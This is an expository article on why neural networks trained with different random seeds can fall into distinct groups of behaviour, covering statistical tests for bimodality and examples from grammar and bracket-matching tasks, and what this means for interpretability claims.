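# Bimodal outcomes across random seeds in neural network training, and what they mean for interpretability claims

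## What differs between two runs of the same training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training starts from random values and searches for good ones. If researchers repeat training on the same data and change only the random seed, which determines the random choices, they get a different network each time. The differences are usually small, but sometimes the networks fall into two or more distinct groups that score alike on familiar inputs and behave differently on unfamiliar ones. Statisticians call a distribution with two separate peaks bimodal. Such grouping matters for interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, because findings from one network may apply only to its group.

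### Weights, loss and seeds

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. A small image classifier has millions of them and a large language model has billions. Training also needs a measure of error called the loss, a single number that falls as the network's outputs get closer to the right answers in the training data. For a language model, the right answer is the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text.

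Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer takes a batch of training examples and works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. It then moves each weight the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate sets the length of each step. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Training may take dozens of epochs or, for large language models, about one.

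Gradient descent starts from random weights. (If all the weights began equal, the units within a layer would receive identical updates and always compute the same thing.) Computers generate these random numbers with a formula that starts from a single integer, the random seed, so the same seed always yields the same sequence. The seed commonly also fixes the order of the training examples, and sometimes dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training, but this depends on the code. In the vision-language experiments of *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed controlled the starting weights and dropout but not the data shuffling, so all three runs in each group used the examples in the same order.

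A training recipe is everything about training except the seed (architecture, data, optimiser, settings, length). A run executes a recipe with one seed and yields one trained network. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, makes the same distinction and treats running a recipe A with a fresh seed as drawing a network h at random from a distribution H_A, which the recipe alone determines. The claim "this recipe produces networks that do X" is then about H_A, and a single network is a sample of size one.

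A tiny change to one weight can make two training runs differ nearly as much as using different seeds. Jordan trained pairs of image classifiers with identical seeds, but made one starting weight 0.1% larger in one member of each pair. After 128 epochs, the two disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for pairs with entirely different seeds. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all other randomness from training and got the same kind of divergence by changing one weight early on. Networks quickly became less sensitive to such changes as training went on, and pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable.

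This sensitivity makes it hard to attribute the variation between runs to any one source of randomness. In Jordan's 64-epoch runs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.158 percentage points when only the starting weights varied and 0.160 when every source varied. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar result for language models of 300 million parameters. Varying only the starting weights, or only the data order, gave around nine tenths of the full spread in loss, though there were only five runs per condition.

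### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers normally test a network in-distribution, on examples that were not used in training but come from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution test uses examples from a different source, often one that the experimenters built to distinguish between rules that give the same answers on the training data.

An invented example shows why the second kind of test matters. Suppose a network is trained to answer yes to lists of four different numbers that rise throughout, such as 2, 5, 6, 9, and no to lists that fall throughout, such as 9, 6, 5, 2. It could learn the rule "the last number is larger than the first" or the rule "the largest number comes last". Both rules give the correct answer for every such list, so a network following either one scores perfectly on the training data and on any in-distribution test, however long. But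 for the list 3, 9, 1, 5, the first rule gives yes and the second gives no. On randomly shuffled lists, the two rules disagree a quarter of the time.

The training loss doesn't favour either rule here. If the architecture or the optimiser favours one, every run will follow it. If neither does, the seed may determine which rule a run follows, and then two runs with equal in-distribution scores can follow different rules. Researchers have built tests of this sort from English grammar and strings of brackets.

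### The ordinary case

Most measurements of run-to-run variation show less dramatic differences. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) scanned seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. The scan covered 500 runs trained until accuracy stopped rising and 10,000 shorter runs.

| CIFAR-10 runs | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
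|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 converged | 90.70 | 0.20 | 90.14 | 91.41 |
| 10,000 short | 90.02 | 0.23 | 89.01 | 90.83 |

The histogram of the converged runs had one narrow peak. Picard was more concerned about the extremes than the shape, because the 1.82-point accuracy gap between the best and worst short runs would pass for a publishable improvement in computer vision. The spread did not shrink after the networks converged, so Picard inferred that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. The study had a budget of 1,000 GPU-hours, and Picard described its accuracy as roughly the state of the art of 2016.

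Jordan tested that inference directly by splitting the CIFAR-10 test set into two halves of 5,000 images and checking whether seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. The test used 60,000 runs at each of several training lengths. After short training, the seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other, but after 64 epochs this relation had almost vanished. The best network on the first half was no better than average on the second, and the top quarter of runs on the first half beat the second-half average by 0.02 points, so their high scores were mostly due to luck with those particular images.

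The reasoning behind this can be made exact. Across seeds, a recipe fails on test image i with some probability ε_i. Suppose failures on different images are independent. Then accuracy on n images will vary between runs with variance

(1/n²) × Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)

even if all the networks are equally good on the unlimited supply of images from which the test set came. One pair of images shows how well the supposition holds. Of the 60,000 networks, 36.2% classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second; independence predicts that 22.0% would get both right, and 21.8% did. Only variance beyond the formula's amount points to real differences in quality. Jordan subtracted the formula's amount from the observed variance, rescaled by n/(n − 1), and arrived at a true standard deviation of 0.033 points for the 64-epoch runs, where the test set had shown 0.149. For 4-epoch runs the true figure was 0.52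 points, so networks that stop early do differ in quality. Some of the spread among Picard's short runs may therefore have been real.

Jordan also found two exceptions. The first was an unstable training recipe. Across 1,000 runs that adapted the language model BERT-Large to a sentence-comparison task, the true standard deviation was 2.08 points, ten times that of the smaller BERT-Base. The second, more relevant here, involved 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Their true standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 points on a test set of sketches, 58 times the variance. The choice of seed can therefore affect results out-of-distribution even when it barely affects them in-distribution. These figures alone are not evidence of separate groups, because a standard deviation cannot distinguish one broad peak from two narrow ones.

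Later work on language models partly supports the view that variation across seeds is small and unstructured. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was consistent across seeds except in two of the fifty runs, both at the largest size and both with sudden spikes in the loss. Individual answers were less consistent, with agreement between runs of the same size ending at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds at 3 billion parameters, while scores on a grammar benchmark varied by 1.6 points.

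Other results limit how far Jordan's conclusion generalizes. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes large swings in benchmark accuracy among models of 1.3 billion parameters, even with the data order held fixed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), scores varied between fine-tuning runs about twice as much as the choice of 1,000 test questions could explain. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studies how often one can prove that small changes to an image will leave a network's answer unchanged. For networks trained on handwritten digits, the seeds that did well on one test set also did well on a second, with correlations of at least 96.6%. On another dataset, Mars Frost, the correlation was as low as 31.1%.

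The most thorough of these later studies concerns image generators. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained several hundred and scored them by Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Retraining with a new seed changed the score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from the same network, so the networks themselves differed. The standard deviation across seeds stayed at roughly 1–2% of the score from the smallest model to the largest. Dufour and colleagues also repeated one run 24 times with every seed fixed. Tiny differences in how the processors added numbers still made the final weights differ by some 5–6%, but the scores barely changed, so networks with considerably different weights can evidently be almost equal in quality. The scores across seeds followed a bell curve. The ordinary case is therefore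 a single peak, whose width depends on the training recipe and on what one measures.

### What interpretability research examines

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computation inside a network, which scores don't show. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's main method as dividing a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. In language models, the parts usually belong to a Transformer, an architecture that passes a sequence of tokens through many layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens to draw information from. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as being written in French. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses "circuit" to mean a sparse set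 of components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the full network's performance on a task.

The standard test is ablation, which means disabling a component and seeing how the output changes. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses a common version that replaces a head's output with its average, which removes the information it carried about the particular input. A well-known target is the induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. Ablation results need careful interpretation. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) measured how much a network's predictions improve as it sees more of a text. Removing most other heads appeared to increase this improvement, but a network that has become worse at ordinary prediction also has more to gain from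 context.

Ablation shows, at best, what a component does in the network being tested. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that most circuit analysis studies a single model, and that when a circuit is found in GPT-2 small, a much-studied language model from 2019, nobody typically knows whether it exists under another seed. Cost is part of the reason, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls it too expensive to repeat large training runs with new seeds. Habit may be another. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra complains that much research proceeds as though runs did not vary.

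Interpretability claims are usually meant to apply to more than one network. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the field studies specific "model instances" while aiming at general statements, and has no settled idea of what a representative sample of language models would be. On a task of picking the right name to complete a sentence, *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small, the network the field has studied most, needs three attention heads, while five networks of the same architecture that share a training recipe and differ only in seed need two each. A researcher who analyzes a single trained network has examined one draw from a distribution and may not know whether it is typical.

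## What a bimodal outcome is and how to test for one

How well one network represents its training recipe depends on how results are distributed across random seeds. Most networks resemble the average if the distribution has a single narrow peak, but none may be near the average if it is bimodal. The same networks can form one peak in training loss and two in accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, so whether the distribution is bimodal depends on the measurement.

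Statisticians usually write such a distribution as a mixture of two groups:

p(x) = q f₁(x) + (1 − q) f₀(x)

Here x is a network's score, f₁ and f₀ are the distributions of scores within the first and second groups, and q is the group share, the probability that a run lands in the first group. Drawing a score from p is like tossing a coin that comes up heads with probability q, then drawing from f₁ after heads and from f₀ after tails. In training, the seed takes the place of the coin. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) interpret their results this way in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, with successful runs in one group and failed runs in the other.

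Suppose ten networks from one recipe score 2, 3, 4, 5, 95, 96, 97, 97, 98 and 99% on an out-of-distribution test. Their mean is 59.6% and their standard deviation is 45.8 points. No network scores within 35 points of the mean, and one standard deviation above it is 105%, an impossible score. The formulas for a mixture show where these numbers come from:

mean = q μ₁ + (1 − q) μ₀

variance = q σ₁² + (1 − q) σ₀² + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

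With q = 0.6 and group means of 97 and 3.5, the last term of the variance is 2,098 out of a total of 2,100. The overall standard deviation therefore reflects almost entirely the distance between the groups. Within the groups, scores have standard deviations of only 1.3 and 1.1 points.

Changes in the mean are just as hard to interpret. If a slightly larger model succeeded in seven runs out of ten, the mean would rise by nine points even though neither group's scores had improved. Zhao and colleagues therefore report both the fraction of runs above a cut-off and the mean score of those runs. They set the cut-off at 20% accuracy for one task and 50% for another. If no runs score between the two groups, any cut-off between them gives the same results.

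### Wide spread, skew and overlapping groups

Scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a large standard deviation, 28.9 points, but no peaks. Skewed distributions have one peak and a longer tail on one side, which is common for accuracies close to 100% because they can fall further than they can rise. Heavy-tailed distributions have one peak and more extreme values than a bell curve. In the PolyPythias study, two of the ten runs at the largest model size had loss spikes. These runs might be extreme values from a heavy tail or a small second group. Extreme values should lie at varying distances from the other runs, while runs in a second group should resemble one another, but two runs are too few to tell.

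One popular shortcut confuses skew with bimodality. The bimodality coefficient combines skewness m₃, excess kurtosis m₄ (roughly, how heavy the tails are compared with a bell curve) and sample size n:

BC = (m₃² + 1) / (m₄ + 3(n − 1)² / ((n − 2)(n − 3)))

A bimodality coefficient above 5/9, the value for a flat distribution, supposedly indicates two peaks. In *Good things peak in pairs*, Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013) constructed a strongly skewed set of 100 values that exceeds this threshold despite having one obvious peak. Its coefficient is even higher than that of a similar set with two obvious peaks, because adding the second peak reduced the skew.

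Conversely, two groups don't always produce two peaks. If two normal distributions (bell curves) have equal shares and the same standard deviation σ, their mixture has two peaks only when their means are more than 2σ apart. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002), in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, give a short proof. A bell curve bends downward within one σ of its mean and upward beyond that. By symmetry, the mixture is level halfway between the two means. If the means are more than 2σ apart, this midpoint is more than one σ from each, so both curves bend upward there and their sum has a valley. If the means are closer, both curves bend downward there and the sum has its single peak at the midpoint.

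The required separation is larger when the two groups have unequal shares of the runs. The same authors calculate that groups with shares of 40% and 60% need a separation of about 2.4σ, and groups with 30% and 70% need 2.7σ. The same condition gives about 3.3σ when the smaller group has 10% of the runs. At separations just above these limits, the valley is barely visible.

Human height has a single peak, even though it is a standard textbook example of bimodality. In the American survey data that Schilling and colleagues used, young men averaged 69.3 inches and young women 64.1. That difference of 5.2 inches is too small to produce two peaks, which would require about 6.1. Likewise, the scores of networks that follow two different rules can form a single peak on any test where the rules earn similar scores. A test on which one rule scores near 100% and the other near 0% separates the groups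 as far as possible.

### Histograms and density estimates

The simplest tool is a histogram, which divides the range of scores into bins and counts the runs in each. With few runs, chance alone often produces two tall bins with a shorter one between them. Schilling and colleagues cite a 1964 demonstration with twelve histograms, each of 50 random draws from a single normal distribution, and judge that about eight could pass for bimodal. They also describe a 1914 photograph of 175 students lined up by height, which shows two peaks even though all the students were men. Bins that are too wide can hide real bimodality by merging the peaks.

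A kernel density estimate replaces the bins with a smooth curve. It centres a small bell curve on each run's score and averages them:

p̂(x) = (1/n) Σ N(x; xᵢ, h²)

N(x; xᵢ, h²) is a normal curve with mean xᵢ and standard deviation h, called the bandwidth. The estimate is a mixture of normals, so the 2σ rule applies to it. Two runs that score 10 points apart form two peaks if h is below 5 and one peak otherwise. For the ten scores above, a bandwidth of 0.2 points gives nine peaks, one for each distinct score. A bandwidth of 10 gives two peaks, and 40 gives one.

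A plot at a single bandwidth is therefore weak evidence. Skeptric's *Dip Statistic for Multimodality* mentions Silverman's test, which counts the peaks in a density estimate, and identifies choosing the bandwidth as the difficulty. One solution is to find the critical bandwidth, the smallest that leaves only one peak. For the ten scores, it is about 38 points, much larger than the differences within either group.

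### The dip test

Hartigan's dip test needs no bandwidth. Its statistic, which Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, introduced, measures how far the data are from the nearest distribution with one peak. The calculation has three steps:

1. Sort the n scores and draw the empirical distribution function Fₙ(x), the fraction of runs that score x or less. It is a staircase that rises by 1/n at each run.
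2. Among all distributions with a single peak, find the one whose cumulative curve G stays closest to the staircase. Such a curve bends upward until the peak and downward after it.
3. Take the largest vertical distance that remains.

D = min over G of max over x |Fₙ(x) − G(x)|

The staircase is flat between two groups of scores. The cumulative curve of a distribution with one peak cannot climb steeply, level off and climb steeply again, so it cannot match the staircase everywhere. According to Mächler, in *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations*, D ranges from 1/(2n) to 1/4, and it reaches 1/4 when half the values equal one number and the other half equal another. For the ten scores above, D is about 0.19.

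The null hypothesis is that the runs come from a distribution with one peak. A computer draws n numbers from a flat distribution, calculates their dip, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the fraction of these dips at least as large as the observed one. Hartigan and Hartigan chose the flat distribution because, in large samples, it is the single-peaked distribution hardest to distinguish from one with several peaks. In one of Mächler's examples, ratings of 63 university statistics departments have D = 0.0595 and p = 0.087, which is not enough to reject a single peak. In another, the waiting times between eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser give a p-value of about 0.002.

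This choice makes the test cautious, so it often misses real groups. In *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality*, the manual for a widely used software package, Maechler and Ringach (2025) give an example where the result is usually not significant, even though it draws 50 values from each of two normal distributions three standard deviations apart. *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* reports that even with 31,000 values, the test gives significant results only when the separation reaches about 2.4 standard deviations, although the true distribution has two peaks once the separation exceeds 2. A high p-value is therefore poor evidence that a recipe has only one group.

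The test is weakest when one group is small. If nine networks score exactly 100% and one scores exactly 0%, D is 0.05, the lowest possible value for ten runs. D would still be 0.05 however far the tenth score was from the other nine.

Rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that there is more than one peak. It doesn't show how many there are, what caused them, which runs belong to which group, or whether the networks in a group have anything in common besides their scores. Tied scores can make the result misleading. In an example from Maechler and Ringach's manual, the four values 0, 0, 1 and 1 give a p-value of exactly zero, because four draws from a continuous distribution never tie. Accuracies on a small test set often tie, so a tiny p-value from a few runs may partly reflect rounding.

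### Mixture fits and distances between distributions

Another approach is to fit the mixture formula itself and see whether two groups describe the scores better than one. A two-component fit always follows the data at least as closely, so the comparison needs a penalty for complexity. The usual choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which *Finite Mixtures of Skewed Matrix Variate Distributions* (2017) writes in a form equivalent to

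BIC = 2ℓ − k log n

where ℓ is the logarithm of the probability density that the fitted model gives the data, k is the number of free parameters and n is the number of runs. Higher is better in this version, though some authors reverse the sign. A single normal distribution has two parameters, a mean and a standard deviation. A mixture of two has five, because it needs a mean and a standard deviation for each group plus the share q. The mixture must therefore raise 2ℓ by more than 3 log n, which is 6.9 for ten runs and 13.1 for 80. For the ten scores above, BIC is −109.5 with one normal distribution and −57.3 with two, an overwhelming difference. (The fitting procedure must stop either component from shrinking onto a single run, since ℓ would then grow without limit.)

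However, BIC estimates the number of components needed to describe a distribution's shape, which may differ from the number of groups. *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018) gives the example of the Old Faithful data, where one of the two clusters is skewed and needs more than one normal component. In the simulations of *How many data clusters are in the Galaxy data set?* (2021), BIC reliably found four components in 1,000 values from four normal groups, as long as the groups could differ in variance. When the groups had flat distributions, it always found too many components.

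This weakness matters for neural networks because accuracies near the top of the scale are usually skewed. One remedy is to fit components that can be skewed. *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models* compared four families of components on simulated non-normal data. Only the most flexible family, which allows both skew and heavy tails, kept the rate of spurious extra groups below 5%. Another remedy is to use the integrated completed likelihood, which subtracts a further penalty when it is unclear which component each run belongs to. This penalty is large when two heavily overlapping components describe one skewed peak, and almost zero when the groups are well separated.

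To follow a distribution as models grow, Zhao and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far scores must move to turn one distribution into another. For two sets of n runs, one sorts both sets, pairs the lowest with the lowest and so on, and takes the root mean square of the differences:

W₂ = √[(1/n) Σ (x₍ᵢ₎ − y₍ᵢ₎)²]

Suppose four of ten small models score 0% and six score 100%, while two of ten larger models score 0% and eight score 100%. Two pairs then differ by 100 points, and the distance is 44.7. The distance would also be 44.7 if every run improved by 44.7 points, so it measures change but cannot detect groups by itself.

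Zhao and colleagues calculate the distance from the score distribution at each model size to the one at the largest size, and treat a sudden fall as the point where highly successful runs first appear. Distances between neighbouring sizes would locate a change more directly. The distance between two neighbours is always at least as large as the fall from one to the next, so a sharp fall guarantees a large change at that step. But a large change may not produce a fall if the scores don't move toward the distribution at the largest size.

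### Peaks that come from the metric

Some scoring methods create peaks on their own. Exact-match accuracy, for instance, counts an answer as correct only if every token is right. Suppose six networks write 40-digit answers and make errors independently at each digit, with each network's error rate about a third of the previous one's.

| Error rate per digit | Chance that all 40 digits are right |
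|---|---|
| 30% | below 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.5% |
| 3% | 29.6% |
| 1% | 66.9% |
| 0.3% | 88.7% |
| 0.1% | 96.1% |

The networks' error rates form an even progression, but their exact-match scores cluster near the top and bottom of the range. With hundreds of seeds, the networks could form a single broad peak when plotted by error rate on a logarithmic scale, but two peaks when plotted by exact-match accuracy.

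To check for this, Zhao and colleagues use an error score without a pass mark:

error(f, X) = (1/|X|) Σ over x in X of maxᵢ L(f(x₀…xᵢ₋₁), xᵢ)

For each test sequence x, the network f receives the correct tokens up to each position and predicts the next one. L is the loss on that prediction. The score takes the largest loss in each sequence and averages these over the test set X. A single wrong token makes an exact match fail, so the largest loss reflects the same failures as exact-match scoring. Averaging over all tokens would hide these failures because errors are rare. The score is also continuous, because the maximum of continuous functions is continuous. The networks that Zhao and colleagues trained to add numbers still formed two clusters on this score.

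That result rules out a hard threshold as the only cause, but a smooth curve can also turn one peak into two if it is steep in the middle and flat on both sides. The chances in the table, for example, are a continuous function of the error rate, and they still bunch at the ends. Such a curve cannot remove networks from the middle of the ranking. If the runs leave a wide gap in accuracy, in loss and in the logarithm of the loss, the choice of scale is unlikely to be responsible. Thresholds can also hide groups. In experiments with multiple-choice questions, Zhao and colleagues found clusters in the loss among networks whose accuracies were all very low.

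### Runs from more than one recipe

The experimenter's choices can also produce groups. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) trained 200 networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, varying the random starting weights and the learning rate. They compared the networks using canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds weighted sums of neurons in one network that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of neurons in another. Two layers therefore count as similar if they carry the same information in different arrangements.

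Morcos and colleagues measured the distance between the eighth layers of every pair of 200 networks. They found five distinct clusters, one of them far from the other four, although all the networks had reached similar training loss. The clusters almost perfectly matched groups that an earlier study had found by ablating increasing amounts of each network and measuring its performance. The clusters were evidently real, but they corresponded to the learning rate.

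This finding is about five sets of training recipes and gives no evidence that a single recipe leads to several groups. The cluster sizes also don't estimate group shares, because they depend on how many networks the experimenters trained at each learning rate. To find the seed's effect, one would have to look for clusters within each learning rate.

Ordinary differences between recipes can have the same effect. The mean accuracies of Picard's converged and short CIFAR-10 runs are about three standard deviations apart, so a histogram of equal numbers from both would probably show two peaks. Pooling runs from different software versions or points in training carries the same risk.

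### Whether ten runs can show two groups

A small sample can hide two real groups or suggest two where there is only one. Schilling and colleagues found by simulation that histograms usually show two groups clearly when each group has at least 25 values and the means are about three standard deviations apart. Most seed studies have far fewer runs, though Zhao and colleagues trained 200 or 250 per model size for their synthetic tasks. Selection makes the problem worse. Schilling and colleagues knew of only two photographs that purported to show separate peaks for male and female height, and wondered how many instructors had lined up their students, seen nothing interesting and taken no photograph. A researcher who examines many test sets and model sizes and then publishes the most striking histogram makes the same kind of selection.

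*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* is a good test of the concept because its results vary widely and its sample is small. The study trained ten networks on handwritten digits, stopping each at 99.4% test accuracy. For each of 100 test images, a program tried to prove that changing each pixel by at most ε would not alter the network's answer. The table gives the number of successful proofs.

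| ε | Mean proofs per 100 images | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |

The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. At the middle setting, the standard deviation of proofs was about 29 points, and the best and worst networks were 83 points apart. Chance in the choice of images cannot explain this spread, because it contributes a standard deviation of at most 5 points if results on different images are independent. The close agreement between the study's two test sets, noted earlier, also indicates that the networks differ.

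It does not follow that they form two groups. A standard deviation of 28.9 is exactly what an even spread from 0 to 100 would give. The following two invented sets of ten scores both have a mean of 54.3, a sample standard deviation of 28.9 and a range of 83:

- 12, 21, 29, 39, 50, 60, 69, 80, 88, 95
- 10, 29, 31, 33, 38, 72, 75, 79, 83, 93

The upper set is almost evenly spaced, while the lower set has two groups of five separated by a gap of 34 points. The summary figures can rule out only the most extreme case, in which every network is at one end of the range or the other. In that case, a mean of 54.3 would require five or six of the ten networks to be at the top, and the standard deviation would be about 43.

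The metric may also be misleading. Each proof passes or fails at a chosen ε, and a proof that takes more than five minutes counts as a failure. Raising ε from 0.006 to 0.008 lowers the mean by 59 points, and the spread is widest between those values. Networks that differ smoothly in how much change they can withstand would produce this pattern, because a pass/fail threshold in the middle of their range magnifies small differences. A continuous alternative would be to average, across images, the largest ε at which the proof succeeds. Without such a check, the study is strong evidence that seeds greatly affect certified robustness, but weak evidence that the networks form separate groups.

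Ten runs can reveal two groups when the gap between them is wide, the scores within each group are close together, and both groups have several members. The ten scores at the start of this section meet all three conditions. But they give only a rough estimate of the group share, q, because six successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88%. If one group accounts for a tenth of runs, ten seeds will miss it about a third of the time.

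## Networks that learn different rules from the same data

A histogram with two peaks shows that networks fall into two groups, but not how the groups differ. Researchers investigate this with tests on which two known rules give different answers, as in the earlier example with lists of numbers. Two well-studied cases use English questions and strings of brackets.

### Rules that agree on the training data

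English speakers turn "My parrot does fly" into a question by moving the auxiliary (the helping verb, here "does") to the front. When a sentence has two auxiliaries, only one moves, and at least two rules could determine which. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary. The hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, and which one that is depends on the sentence's structure.

| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
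|---|---|---|
| My parrot does chase the cats that do sleep. | Does my parrot chase the cats that do sleep? | Does my parrot chase the cats that do sleep? |
| My parrot who doesn't talk does fly. | Doesn't my parrot who talk does fly? | Does my parrot who doesn't talk fly? |

Only the second statement shows that the linear rule is wrong for English. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) recount the debate such sentences started in linguistics. Children consistently follow the hierarchical rule, although they probably hear very few sentences that distinguish it from the linear one. Noam Chomsky took this as evidence of an inborn bias, but other linguists dispute that such sentences are so rare.

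Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen built a dataset that puts neural networks in a similar position. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) describes its design. Half of the 100,000 training examples pair a statement with its question. In these statements the main auxiliary is always the first auxiliary, so both rules give the correct question. The other half only require the network to copy a statement, and they include sentences like the one about the parrot who doesn't talk. A marker word after each statement indicates which task applies. The network therefore sees such sentences in training but never their question forms, which it must produce in the out-of-distribution test.

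In symbols, a set of training inputs D is ambiguous between rules r₁ and r₂ if

r₁(x) = r₂(x) for every x in D

A useful out-of-distribution test T consists of inputs where r₁(x) ≠ r₂(x). Two networks have learned different solutions, in the behavioural sense, if they give the same answers on inputs like those in D but follow different rules on T. This definition covers only the networks' outputs, and it depends on the choice of test, since two networks that agree throughout T might disagree on sentences that T leaves out.

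For question formation, out-of-distribution accuracy is the share of test sentences on which a network gives the hierarchical rule's answer. A network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%, and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%. Only a network that consistently moves the wrong auxiliary can score 0%, because guessing would score higher. Picking at random from the dataset's four auxiliaries (do, does, don't and doesn't) would put the right one first about 25% of the time, and picking at random between the two in the sentence would do so 50% of the time.

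The training objective can influence which rule a network learns. Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five grammar tasks, with five seeds each. Only one objective, predicting every token of both the input and the output, consistently led to high out-of-distribution accuracy. They argue that the linear rule is simpler only when considering the moved word alone, and that hierarchical structure may be the simpler description for predicting whole sentences.

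### Question formation with 80 seeds

Zhao and colleagues trained 80 networks per setting on question formation. They kept the questions ambiguous throughout and varied only the sentences in the copying task, according to an early version of their study, *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025). Some of the copying sentences are centre-embedded, with a relative clause between the subject and the main verb ("My parrot who doesn't talk does fly"). Others are right-branching, with the clause at the end ("My parrot does chase the cats that do sleep").

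Copying a centre-embedded sentence doesn't directly show the network which auxiliary to move in a question. It can still influence which rule the network learns, because the network learns to predict each word from the words before it. In right-branching sentences the verb closely follows its subject, so nearby words are enough to predict the verb's form. In the centre-embedded sentence "My parrots that the cat does chase do fly", the final "do" has to agree with "parrots", although "cat" is closer. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, argue that a tree structure tracks such subject-verb pairs more efficiently than a record of neighbouring words, and they therefore call centre-embedded sentences hierarchy-inducing.

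In the histograms of Zhao and colleagues, runs shift from a peak near 0% to a peak near 100% as the share of hierarchy-inducing sentences rises. At intermediate mixtures, the same training recipe produces both kinds of network. Mainly the number of runs in each peak changes, so the mean can rise gradually while the most common score jumps from near 0% to near 100% when the hierarchical group becomes the larger one. Eighty runs give a tighter estimate of each group's share than ten. If 56 of the 80 followed the hierarchical rule, the 95% confidence interval for that group's share would be roughly 59% to 80%.

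Depth changes the shape of the distribution as well. Most six-layer networks score 100% and some score 0%, whereas the three-layer networks form a single peak near 70%. The mean cannot distinguish these patterns. If seven in ten six-layer networks scored 100% and the rest 0%, their mean would also be 70%, with a standard deviation of 46 points. But almost any three-layer network would get about three in ten sentences wrong, while a six-layer network would get all of them right or all wrong, depending on its seed.

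An average over a few seeds is sometimes enough to work out how the individual networks scored. In one variant that Ahuja and colleagues tested, 12-layer networks were trained to predict only the question, and their average accuracy was 60%. Three of the five seeds reached 100%, so the other two must have scored about 0%. With the objective that covers every token, the average was 76%. Five networks that each scored exactly 0% or 100% would average a multiple of 20%, so at least one of these networks must have scored somewhere in between.

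### Counting brackets or nesting them

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied a simpler task in which small Transformers classify strings of brackets as true or false. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. The two candidate rules are

counting: true if o(n) = c(n)

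nesting: true if o(n) = c(n) and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n

The extra condition in the nesting rule means that each closing bracket must match an earlier opening one. In the string (()))(, for example, the difference o(j) − c(j) runs 1, 2, 1, 0, −1, 0. The counting rule gives true because the difference ends at zero, but the nesting rule gives false because the difference falls below zero at the fifth symbol.

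Half the training strings satisfy both rules and half satisfy neither, so Li and colleagues had to exclude strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested. Only one in m + 1 strings with m opening and m closing brackets is properly nested, so at length 20 this excludes ten out of eleven strings with equal numbers. The out-of-distribution test consists of 1,000 strings of the excluded kind, on which the two rules disagree. Li and colleagues define accuracy by the nesting rule, so a network that follows it scores 100% and one that follows the counting rule scores 0%.

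This test is weaker than its counterpart in question formation because the nesting rule labels every test string "false". A network that rejected every unfamiliar-looking string would also score 100%. A high score therefore rules out the counting rule but is less conclusive evidence that the network follows the nesting rule.

The study covers 270 networks trained with 18 recipes. Each recipe combines one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each training step. Each recipe was run 15 times, once with each combination of five sets of starting weights and three orders of the training data. All the networks reached at least 99% in-distribution accuracy.

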